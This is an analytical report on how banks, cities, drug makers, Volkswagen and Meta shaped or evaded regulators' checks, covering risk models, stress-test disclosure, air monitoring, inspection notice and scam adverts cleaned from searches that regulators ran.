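Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements. These banks had a reason to develop favourable models in advance, but doing so had not yet lowered those requirements. Plosser and Santos also compared the banks only with one another, and did not check which banks' estimates best predicted defaults.

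### Trading losses larger than predicted

Banks also hold shares, bonds and derivatives for trading, and predict how much they might lose on them. Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, about one in 100 at the 99 percent level that the Basel rules use. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR, but its losses should not exceed that VaR more often.

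Supervisors decide which models to scrutinise by counting exceptions, the days on which losses exceed VaR. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year gets no special scrutiny. A bank with five to nine has to show that its model is sound and usually has to hold more capital. If there are ten or more, the supervisor presumes the model is inaccurate and may stop the bank from using it.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, collected 497 quarterly counts of exceptions from the public filings of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013. A correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009.

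The crisis alone does not explain the pattern. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions the following quarter, after allowing for conditions that affected all banks in that quarter and for lasting differences between banks. The effect was stronger for banks with larger trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank whose capital was one standard deviation lower understated its VaR by about 20 percent.

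Begley and colleagues also compared banks that could expect to avoid extra scrutiny with banks that were likely to face it anyway. The first group, with up to three exceptions in the previous three quarters, averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter. The second group, with four to eight, averaged 2.38. The researchers argue that a bank that already expects extra scrutiny has less reason to be careful, and that the quality of its model is unlikely to change abruptly at the threshold. But the second group has only 24 observations, and a poor model may keep failing while markets remain turbulent, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the link with capital.

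### Did the banks simply know their borrowers better?

A bank that has lent to a company for twenty years may know that the company has careful managers and loyal customers. A low estimate of the company's risk could be more accurate than other banks' estimates, and would also let the bank hold less capital.

The German data are strong evidence against this explanation. If the banks had better information about the companies they rated as safe, those companies should have defaulted no more often than the banks predicted, but they defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on loans where their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, even to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its own low estimate would have had less reason to charge more. Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could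 do so for only a small part of the sample.

The winner's curse is another innocent explanation. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic estimate may offer the best terms and win. Its new loans will then turn out riskier than it predicted, even if it was honest. This fits the finding that the errors were worse in loans made after the reform, and Behn and colleagues cannot rule it out. But it does not readily explain why banks with less capital reported lower risk than better capitalised banks for the same company at the same time.

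Plosser and Santos could not run such a test against defaults on the American loans, but they could follow each bank over time. A bank's risk estimates fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio was low. A lasting advantage in judging borrowers or a lasting taste for risk cannot explain this pattern. The estimates of banks with little capital were also less closely related to loan interest rates, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of their estimates.

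Other studies of syndicated loans show that honest disagreement is common. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks differed substantially in their estimates for the same loans, but only a few consistently estimated higher or lower default probabilities than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, treat such differences as genuine disagreement and find more of it for larger loans. A supervisor therefore cannot infer underreporting from one unusually low estimate, but it is suspicious if a bank's estimates fall together when the bank is short of capital.

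The trading study does not depend on knowledge of borrowers. If a bank understood its own trades better than outsiders did, it should have had no more exceptions than its VaR implied, whatever its capital.

The three studies make a strong case that incentives lowered the estimates. They are less informative about intent, because none had internal documents showing why a bank chose a figure. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging outright fraud, and they think their results could reflect supervisors who were either captured by the banks or naive.

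### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man who placed many of the bets the London Whale because his positions were so large. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) used the bank's internal emails and recorded calls, along with interviews, to reconstruct what the bank told its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

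The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The OCC received regular reports on the office, but they combined its investments and gave no separate results for the derivatives portfolio. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. In January 2012 the office told the OCC that the book containing these trades would shrink.

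Some of the office's monthly reports then stopped arriving, and the OCC did not notice. For about two weeks early that year, the bank also stopped sending daily profit and loss figures for its investment bank, a separate division. An OCC examiner said that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had ordered the halt because he thought the OCC was getting too much information. The chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, attributed it to worries about leaks of the bank's data. Those figures would not have revealed the Whale's losses, but the bank was able to cut off a report its supervisor relied on.

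The change of risk model is the clearest example of a measure influencing attention. In January the derivatives trades pushed the whole bank's VaR over its $125 million limit. Dimon and another executive approved a temporary increase to $140 million while the office sought approval for a new model. Emails show the office pressing the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended although the traders had not reduced their risk. They then enlarged the portfolio.

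The bank disclosed both the breach and the new model to the OCC in its routine reports, but the OCC did not ask why the trades had broken the limit or how a model could halve the office's apparent risk. It also failed to investigate breaches of other limits. Earlier, in December 2010, the OCC had told the office to document how it managed its investments. Ina Drew, who ran the office, objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure that the office complied.

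Newspapers reported the trades in April 2012. When the OCC asked about them, the bank at first replied with general assurances and combined figures. On 13 April Braunstein told investors that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that this was untrue.

JPMorgan withdrew the model in May and raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Its own inquiry found that a spreadsheet had mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look about half as volatile. The bank had started work on the model in 2011, before the breach, and believed that the old one overstated risk. It admitted serious mistakes by the office and its managers, but said that senior management had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone.

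In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and admitted wrongdoing in its settlement with the SEC. It paid another $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission that October. American prosecutors had charged two former employees with hiding losses, but dropped the case in 2017.

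The omissions from the reports are good evidence that JPMorgan limited what the OCC could see. Fuller reports might not have changed what the OCC examined, though, since it did not pursue the warnings it had. The emails show that the office wanted the new model in order to end a breach of the bank's own limit, which is different from wanting to divert the OCC's attention. The lower figure could have diverted it whether or not the office intended that.

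### A floor under model-based capital

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank must add up its loans and other assets twice, once using its models' risk weights and once using the standard weights set out in the rules. Once the floor is fully in force, the total used to set the bank's capital requirement must be at least 72.5 percent of the standard total.

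Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are 100 billion under the standard weights and 60 billion under its own models. Without the floor, an 8 percent requirement means 4.8 billion of capital. With the full floor of 72.5 percent, the bank must use 72.5 billion, which raises the requirement to 5.8 billion, and lowering its own estimates further would not reduce it. A floor of 55 percent would not affect this bank, because its 60 billion is already above the 55 billion minimum.

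That lower figure is the European Union's level for 2026. The EU began at 50 percent in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans, including those to companies without a credit rating. The United Kingdom postponed its floor until January 2027. It is due to start at 60 percent and reach 72.5 percent in 2030.

The United States already has a stricter limit. Under a 2010 law, large banks that use their own models must also calculate their capital requirement under the standard American rules and meet the higher of the two. On 19 March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed changes to capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher on a Columbia Law School blog.

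The drawback of a floor is that, for a bank held at it, lending to a risky company adds as much to required capital as lending to a safe one with the same standard weight. The 1988 rules had the same weakness. The 2017 agreement therefore also kept models but restricted them, for example by setting a minimum for estimated default probabilities. Some supervisors have also assigned more staff to checking models. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that extra staff, or models built by supervisors, would be enough, because banks would adapt to those as well.

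The floor limits the savings from low estimates but does not identify which estimates are wrong. Supervisors can decide which ones to check first by comparing banks' estimates for the same borrower. American supervisors expanded their collection of data on syndicated loans in 2009 partly to make such comparisons, and Plosser and Santos used the data. They warn that formal comparisons could encourage banks to report what they expect the other lenders to report. Supervisors would then lose the differences that help them find problems.

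## Checks that firms can see coming: stress tests, inspections and air monitors

Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in an imagined recession. It uses its own models, so it does not have to rely on the banks' risk models. The larger a bank's estimated loss, the more capital it must hold. But a bank that knows how the Fed will calculate the loss may be able to lower the estimate without reducing its real risks.

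The first of these stress tests, in 2009, was an emergency measure. Regulators tested 19 institutions and told ten of them to raise $75 billion between them, according to Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech by a Fed governor who was at the Treasury at the time. Since 2020 the results have also set each bank's stress capital buffer, which it must hold on top of its minimum capital. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula:

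stress capital buffer = fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test + four quarters of planned dividends.

Both terms are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the buffer cannot go below 2.5 percent. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio falls from 13 to 10 percent in the test, and it plans dividends worth 0.5 percent. Its buffer is 3.5 percent, or $35 billion. If it cuts its projected losses by $5 billion, the buffer falls to $30 billion.

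### The Fed publishes its models

The Fed already published the scenario, a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices and other variables, before each year's stress test. It also described its models in general terms and listed their main variables, but it did not publish the models in full.

Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024 to make it disclose the rest of its stress-test models and scenarios. SIFMA, a trade body for securities firms, and other groups argued in a joint letter that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they determine binding capital requirements, so the Fed must publish them and invite comment (SIFMA, 2026). The Fed had announced that same December that it would do so. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, later said that the Board had made the commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025).

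In October 2025, the Fed proposed changes to its stress tests. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a Fed staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), describes a plan to publish every model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its limitations and the alternatives. The Fed would also publish the next year's scenarios for comment each October and settle them by 15 February. It would publish updated model documents by 15 May, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

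The Fed also proposed to seek public comment on any material change to a model before using it. A change would be material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1.

The Fed published the models together with the proposal, so the public could comment only after the disclosure had happened. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, objected that the Fed should have asked first whether disclosure was a good idea, since it could not take the details back.

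In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios much like those it had proposed. It also froze banks' capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. It largely reused the previous year's models for the 2026 test, according to PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026). Barr voted against the freeze, which he said left the buffers at "outdated levels", and saw it as an early sign that the comment process was making the tests stagnate (Barr, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026).

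In the June results, the banks' combined capital fell less than in any test since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Barr had already described the proposed scenario as less severe than most earlier ones. That could explain the small fall by itself, so the result does not show that banks had used the published details to game the test.

On 30 September the Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the only vote against. The final rules closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The Fed will take comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market shocks instead of one,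 and the worse result will count. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results.

### Fairness, planning and outside criticism

The fairness argument, which Bowman called a matter of due process, is that a bank should be able to see and challenge a formula that can require it to hold billions of dollars more capital. Aiken and colleagues add that a bank could work out in advance how much capital a new line of business would need, academics and analysts could find weaknesses in the models, and investors could judge each bank's risks better.

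Banks had also complained that their requirements changed unpredictably from year to year. The Fed expects its reforms to reduce these swings by about half, roughly what averaging two years' results should do. If a bank's result rises from 3 percent to 5 percent, its averaged buffer rises only to 4 percent in the first year. But if the bank really has become riskier, the buffer takes two years to catch up. A bank that makes itself look safer for a single test gets half the reduction in its buffer, but keeps it for two years.

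The benefit of outside criticism depends on who offers it. Barr expects banks to object to the parts of a model that overestimate their losses and to say nothing about the parts that underestimate them. If the Fed responds to these comments, capital requirements could gradually fall even when every comment is correct. Wagner's work on information capture gives some reason for concern, since few people outside an industry have the time and money to keep up with technical rules. Academics could point out the underestimates, but they have much less at stake than the banks.

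### What banks could do with the models

Barr says that some banks gamed the test in the late 2010s by buying what he calls macro hedges, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would have soared as a real recession began.

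Barr does not name the banks or say how many there were. The example also helps both sides, because the banks gamed the test before the Fed published its full models, and supervisors eventually dealt with it. A defender of publication, quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, replied that supervisors could guard against gaming by watching for changes in banks' portfolios during regular examinations. This would take some of the supervisors' attention, and they would have to recognise the purpose of one hedge or unusual purchase among thousands.

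A more lasting response would be for banks to buy assets whose risk the models underestimate. Suppose the Fed's model predicts that a type of property loan would lose 4 percent in a recession, while a bank's own analysts expect 8 percent. A bank that buys these loans earns the interest on a risky loan but needs only as much capital as a safer one would require. Other banks can read the same equations and may buy the same loans, so if the model is wrong, they will all take the losses at once.

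Banks might also invest less in their own risk models and copy the Fed's, a result that Barr and the Fed's staff both call a "model monoculture". The staff memo lists this among the drawbacks of publication, and also warns that the comment process could delay changes to a model while risks build up in the areas the model treats mildly.

Barr's example of a test that fell behind is the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which financed much of the American mortgage market and needed a government rescue in 2008. Their regulator had put its model into a public rule. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force, even as mortgage lending changed. The case shows how a published model can become outdated, but the regulator's failure to update it was a separate problem from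 publication. The Fed has committed to a yearly review.

Barr also argued that the proposed models were too lenient. In the 2024 or 2025 test, he said, the new models of credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion. The Fed's staff expected no material change overall, because a new model of banks' income would largely offset the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relied on the banks' own estimates, which they would have a reason to make more optimistic. When the Fed adopted the reforms, it asked for comment on a revised model of part of that income.

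### When should a regulator keep its model secret?

Leitner and Williams (2023) examined whether regulators should reveal their stress tests to banks in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, published in the Journal of Finance. In their model, banks game a test that is revealed, but secrecy can make them avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing.

Some made-up numbers show why. A bank is considering a loan that would earn it $5 million if it passes the test and cost it $20 million if it fails. With a probability p of passing, the loan is worth making only if

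5p > 20(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 80 percent. If the bank cannot see the model and puts its chance of passing at 70 percent, it turns the borrower away, even if the loan is sound and would in fact have passed. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes this loan, along with any bad loans that the model mistakenly passes.

The regulator can instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. Once the bank thinks its chance of passing is 85 percent, it will lend. But an easier test also passes more bad loans. Leitner and Williams therefore find that some disclosure can still be best, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital would do little harm. The best policy may be to disclose part of the information, so their results do not support complete secrecy or complete publication as a general rule.

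A regulator also gains less from secrecy if banks can already guess the results. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala examined the published results of four early rounds of stress tests. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could have predicted its position fairly well from the previous year's result, without seeing the regulator's equations.

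A strong correlation between banks' losses in successive stress tests is compatible with the complaint that capital requirements were erratic. If every bank's losses rise by half under a harsher scenario, the correlation between the two years is perfect, yet every bank needs more capital. Some correlation is also reasonable, because a bank with many risky loans one year will usually have many the next. Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the Fed could learn more by using more varied scenarios. The rule adopted in 2026 adds a little variety through a second market shock, but it also makes the design of scenarios more predictable.

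### Air monitors that run one day in six

The stress-test evidence does not compare how banks behave under a secret model and a published one. Air pollution allows a more direct comparison. Many American monitors for particles in the air collect a sample only every sixth day, because someone has to fit each filter and send it to a laboratory. The EPA publishes the calendar in advance, so a city or factory can know which days will be sampled.

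Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of particles to track pollution on the other five days. Pollution in the monitored areas was significantly higher when the monitors were off. The average difference was less than 2 percent, but it was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when an area was at greater risk of breaking federal limits.

The six-day monitoring schedule makes innocent explanations unlikely. Traffic and factory output follow a seven-day week, while a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn. There is also no reason to expect the weather to follow a six-day cycle. Satellites are an imperfect substitute for a monitor because they measure particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere instead of at street level, but this should not produce a difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

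A small gap between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days can change whether an area close to the limit is found to comply. From 2012 to 2024 the American annual limit for fine particles was 12 micrograms per cubic metre. If a city averages 11.9 on monitored days and 2 percent more on the others, its true average is about 12.1. The city is over the limit, but its recorded average is under it, so the EPA has no obvious reason to look closer.

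Local governments seem to have been partly responsible. Zou found that cities issued more air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less or put off polluting activities, on days when the monitors were running. Cities have an incentive to do this because breaking the limits brings costly federal requirements. The warnings may well have made the air cleaner on those days, but residents were also exposed to pollution when the monitors were off. The satellite data cannot show which factories, if any, changed their operations to match the monitoring schedule.

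### Notice for foreign drug factories

The FDA also inspects factories abroad that make medicines for Americans. It usually arrives unannounced at factories in the United States, but in 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that foreign factories often got up to 12 weeks' notice. FDA inspectors need visas, travel long distances and want the right staff and records to be available when they arrive, but some told the GAO that notice gave manufacturers time to fix problems before the inspection.

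Staff from the FDA's offices in China and India made some visits with little or no notice, but they took part in only about a quarter of the inspections in those countries. The GAO also found that inspectors often relied on translators supplied by the company. A factory could therefore know when inspectors were coming and supply the person who translated what its workers told them.

The FDA had tried a different approach in India in 2014. According to *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban's book about the generic drug industry, a plant owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy expected inspectors on a Monday in January, but they came on the Sunday and found workers backdating documents for the visit. A day later, the inspectors would have seen a complete set of records and had no apparent reason to question them.

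During the trial, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious classification rose by almost 60 percent in relative terms (for example, from 10 to 16 percent), Eban reports. The increase suggests that surprise helped, but does not show by how much, because the FDA did not assign factories to the two kinds of inspection at random and may also have sent tougher inspectors or chosen more suspicious plants. The FDA ended the trial in 2015 without a public explanation, according to Eban.

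A better-designed trial could have separated these effects. In January 2022 the GAO found that the FDA's plans for new trials of unannounced foreign inspections did not fully follow good practice for designing a pilot programme. It recommended correcting this so that the FDA could learn from the results and decide whether to extend the approach.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad, building on its trials in India and China. The agency said it carried out about 12,000 domestic inspections and 3,000 foreign ones a year. It found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign companies often had weeks to prepare. Foreign factories may be worse on average, and the FDA may choose to visit the riskier ones, so the comparison does not measure the effect of notice. The figures suggest that inspectors still find many problems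 when companies have notice, but do not show how many more they would find without it.

### Cars that recognised the test

American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a fixed sequence of speeds, so Volkswagen could program its diesel cars to recognise the test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions.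 It admitted to the software in September 2015, after California's regulator continued testing and the American authorities threatened not to approve its new models.

### Notice of the standard and notice of the test

A carmaker has to know the limit for nitrogen oxides to design a car that meets it. As long as it does not know where and when someone will measure the exhaust, it has to make the car cleaner to comply. Once it knows the speeds and conditions of the test, it can make the car clean only under those conditions. Regulators cannot keep every detail secret, because manufacturers need a repeatable procedure to compare designs, but they can add measurements on ordinary roads.

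Notice of a check does less harm when the firm's preparations last. If a drug factory uses its 12 weeks to replace a faulty air filter, patients benefit long after the inspectors leave. But it can also use the time to backdate its records, which doesn't make its medicines safer. A bank that raises capital before a stress test is stronger afterwards, but if it buys a short-term hedge instead, it may be no safer a few months later. An overseer deciding how much notice to give can therefore consider how cheaply and quickly a firm could undo its preparations.

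The advantage of knowing about a check in advance also depends on how much the check covers. If an air monitor runs every day, a city gains nothing from knowing its schedule. A factory could still gain from knowing the monitor's location, since the monitor measures only nearby air. More frequent checks cost more, so an overseer who cannot afford them has more reason to keep the timing unpredictable.

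Stress tests are harder because the Fed uses the same model to set the standard and to test banks against it. The model's equations determine how much capital a bank must hold, which is a good reason to let the bank see them, but seeing them would also show it which risks the Fed has underestimated. Publishing the equations after each test would not solve this, because the Fed uses much the same models the following year.

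Barr proposes instead to separate the two roles. The Fed would set capital buffers by a fixed public rule, and raise them enough to make up for the change. It could then vary the stress tests freely and use the results to question banks and find weaknesses. Barr thinks this would also remove the legal case for publishing the models, since the tests would no longer determine the buffers. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to use the tests as a flexible supervisory tool and no longer to set capital.

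Barr accepts that his plan would match capital requirements less closely to each bank's risks. He would let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases. Banks could also game a fixed rule by buying assets whose risk the rule understates, but supervisors could use a stress test that the banks had not seen to identify the ones that did.

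## Meta's scam adverts: cleaning the searches that regulators ran

In 2024 Japanese officials checked Facebook and Instagram for scam adverts using a search tool provided by Meta, which owns both. Meta realised this and began removing the adverts that the officials' searches were likely to find. Reuters reported this on 31 December 2025, using internal Meta documents from the previous four years.

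Meta's Ad Library, launched in 2018, is a public website where anyone can search the adverts on Facebook and Instagram. A search for a celebrity's name, or for a phrase such as "guaranteed profit", brings up adverts that use it. Many of the adverts that worried Japanese officials in 2024 used a celebrity's face or name without permission to promote fraudulent investments, so an official could search for the celebrity and see within seconds whether such adverts were still running.

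Officials had few other ways to check. In June 2024 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked Meta and four other companies to do more about these adverts. Meta wrote in its completed questionnaire, *SNS等におけるなりすまし型「偽広告」への対応に関するヒアリングシート*, that between 5 March and 1 June it had removed about 5.3 million scam adverts aimed at Japan. That figure does not show how many Meta missed. The ministry's review of the companies' replies, *SNS等におけるなりすまし型「偽広告」への対応に関する事業者ヒアリング総括* (2024), reports that Meta, Google and X did not answer when asked how many adverts they had rejected before publication, in some cases because they could not count them.

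Meta's questionnaire cited the Ad Library as an example of the company's transparency. An internal Meta document described regulators' searches of the library as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

### From Japanese searches to a global playbook

Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, so it began a drive to remove scam adverts. Part of the drive focused on the Ad Library. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library most often used to find scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Facebook and Instagram.

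Within a few months, a memo reported that staff had found fewer than 100 such adverts in the last week and none in the final four days. This count covered only adverts that turned up in the searches. According to figures Meta gave the ministry, it had removed an average of about 400,000 scam adverts aimed at Japan a week that spring.

According to the documents, staff wanted to make problematic adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They also wrote of managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, meaning how common scams appeared to be.

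Meta then used the method elsewhere. Staff wrote that they had built "a vast keyword list by country" to imitate the searches regulators might run. Meta also changed the library to show only active adverts by default, so adverts it had already blocked no longer appeared. Its systems rechecked every advert that a new search returned, to catch scams they had missed. Managers considered removing keyword search, but decided against it because they expected regulators to object. Meta told Reuters that it is not considering removing it.

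The searches became part of what the documents call a "general global playbook", which Meta used in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Most of the playbook is about delaying compulsory verification of advertisers. Under the playbook, Meta would promise a voluntary scheme about a year before a government was likely to require verification, and ask for time to let the scheme work. Six months later, it would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification compulsory for everyone, Meta would ask for an extension.

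This part of the playbook is closer to ordinary lobbying because it aims to influence the rule and its timing. In Hong Kong, for example, Meta staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a Meta lobbyist credited "skillful negotiations" with removing a requirement to verify financial advertisers. Cleaning the searches was steering in a stricter sense because it changed the evidence officials would see when deciding whether Meta needed more scrutiny.

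### What a count of zero can hide

Suppose Meta carries 10,000 scam adverts in a country, and officials' usual searches find 200 of them. Deleting any 200 scam adverts would cut the total by 2 percent, but if Meta deleted the 200 that officials find, their usual searches would show none.

| | Scams the searches find | Other scams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Meta deletes 200 at random | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
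| Meta deletes the 200 that the searches find | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

If Meta deletes the scam adverts that officials can find, their count falls to zero while 9,800 others keep running. Deleting the same number at random would lower both the officials' count and the total by 2 percent.

The general rule is simple. Let s be the share of all scam adverts that the searches find, a the fraction of these that Meta deletes, and b the fraction that it deletes of all the others. Then

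fall that officials see = a

true fall = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Unless the searches find every scam, the two results match only if a equals b, meaning Meta is equally thorough in cleaning the adverts officials can find and those they can't.

In practice b may well be above zero. Meta told the Japanese ministry that it feeds information about the scams it finds into its automatic detection systems, so deleting one advert may help Meta catch others like it. If the drive led Meta to delete 30 percent of the scams outside the searches, the true total would fall by about 31 percent. But scammers can open new accounts and switch to a celebrity nobody has searched for yet, which would reduce b or make it negative.

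An official who repeats a search may find fewer scams because Meta rechecked the adverts that the first search returned and removed the fraudulent ones. This protects the people who would have seen those adverts, but it makes the second count a poor guide to the rest of the platform.

### The price of verifying everyone

According to Meta's documents, verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion. Blocking unverified advertisers could also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent, or about $7.9 billion of the $164.5 billion it made in 2024. Staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, but the company decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

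In November 2024, staff considered volunteering to verify everyone. A strategy document said that Meta could then spread the work over time and "set our own definitions of verification". Meta planned to announce the policy in the first half of 2025, but postponed and then cancelled it for reasons the documents do not give.

Taiwan left Meta less room to delay. A 2023 law required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators granted Meta's request for more time, but they were dissatisfied with what it did next and in 2024 demanded verification of all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that each unverified scam advert would bring a $180,000 fine, and calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan. Meta hurried to comply before the deadline.

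Taiwan's digital ministry says stricter regulation cut investment scam adverts by 96 percent and adverts impersonating people by 94 percent. Meta's tests in markets with compulsory verification found an immediate fall in scam adverts of at most 29 percent. The ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over a longer period. During that period, the ministry also built an AI system to scan Meta's adverts and opened a website for reporting them, so verification probably caused only part of the fall. Meta's result gives some support to its argument that verification is "not a silver bullet".

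Scammers often aim an advert at several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same adverts more often in the other countries, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too. Taiwan's figures could therefore improve partly because the scams had moved to other countries, which a regulator counting only Taiwanese adverts would not notice. Meta's staff concluded that Meta had to verify advertisers worldwide to avoid merely relocating the scams.

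### Did Meta remove the scams or only hide them?

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that removing scam adverts from the library was not misleading, because Meta also removed them from its platforms. The documents support him on the platform removals, so the people who would have seen those adverts were better off. Stone also said that when fewer scams appear in the library, "there are fewer scam ads on the platform". This is true, but the example above shows that the reduction can be very small.

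Stone's better evidence is that user reports of scams fell by 50 percent in a year. Users report the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, whatever keywords regulators search for, so cleaning a few searches should not halve the reports. Reports can also fall because people give up on reporting, or because scams become more convincing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said in an earlier announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*, that Meta did not give users a simple way to report illegal content. But if the reporting tools were equally poor in both years, they would not explain the fall. Stone gave no separate figure for Japan.

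There is also an innocent reason to start with popular searches. Scammers presumably use the most recognisable celebrities most often, so searching for those names may find many scams quickly. That could explain the original list of Japanese keywords, but it is a less convincing explanation for lists that staff built to imitate regulators. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

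To decide between these readings, someone independent of Meta would need a random sample of the adverts that Japanese users saw before, during and after the drive. Adverts seen by more people should be more likely to be selected, since scams matter more when they reach more people. Reviewers would judge whether each advert was a scam without knowing its date or whether it matched one of Meta's keywords. If scams became as rare among adverts that matched none of the keywords as among those that matched, Meta would have cleaned up the platform as a whole. If they became rare only among the matching adverts, the drive would mainly have changed what officials saw.

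Only Meta has the data for such a sample. Officials could run a rougher test by searching for names and phrases that nobody had searched for before. They would have to save the first results, because Meta's systems recheck whatever a search finds. They would also have to keep choosing new terms, because Meta can learn the old ones.

Police figures are a partial check from outside the company. Japan recorded 808 cases of investment fraud through social media in April 2024 and 453 in September, a fall of 44 percent. In nearly half the cases, the victim first came into contact with the fraudster through an online advert, and Facebook and Instagram were among the services where such contact most often began. The fall is consistent with a real reduction in scam adverts. But Reuters does not give exact dates for the drive, and Meta removed about a million Japanese scam adverts in a separate operation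 that April, so the drive may not explain the fall.

The improvement does not seem to have lasted across online advertising as a whole. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *なりすまし広告詐欺等に対する総務省の取組について* (2026), a briefing on fake celebrity adverts, reports 9,523 cases in 2025, almost 50% more than in 2024, with losses of ¥128.8 billion. Adverts were the most common first contact, in 3,785 cases, and cases that began this way had been increasing since March 2025. The figures combine all social media companies, so scams may have moved from Meta to its competitors.

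### What Japan did next

Meta avoided the compulsory verification it had feared in Japan, but the documents do not establish that cleaner searches were the reason. The memo that reported the fall to zero said the government had noticed, and cited an interview in which a prominent member of the ruling party said fraudulent adverts were already decreasing. The politician did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and the communications ministry declined to comment.

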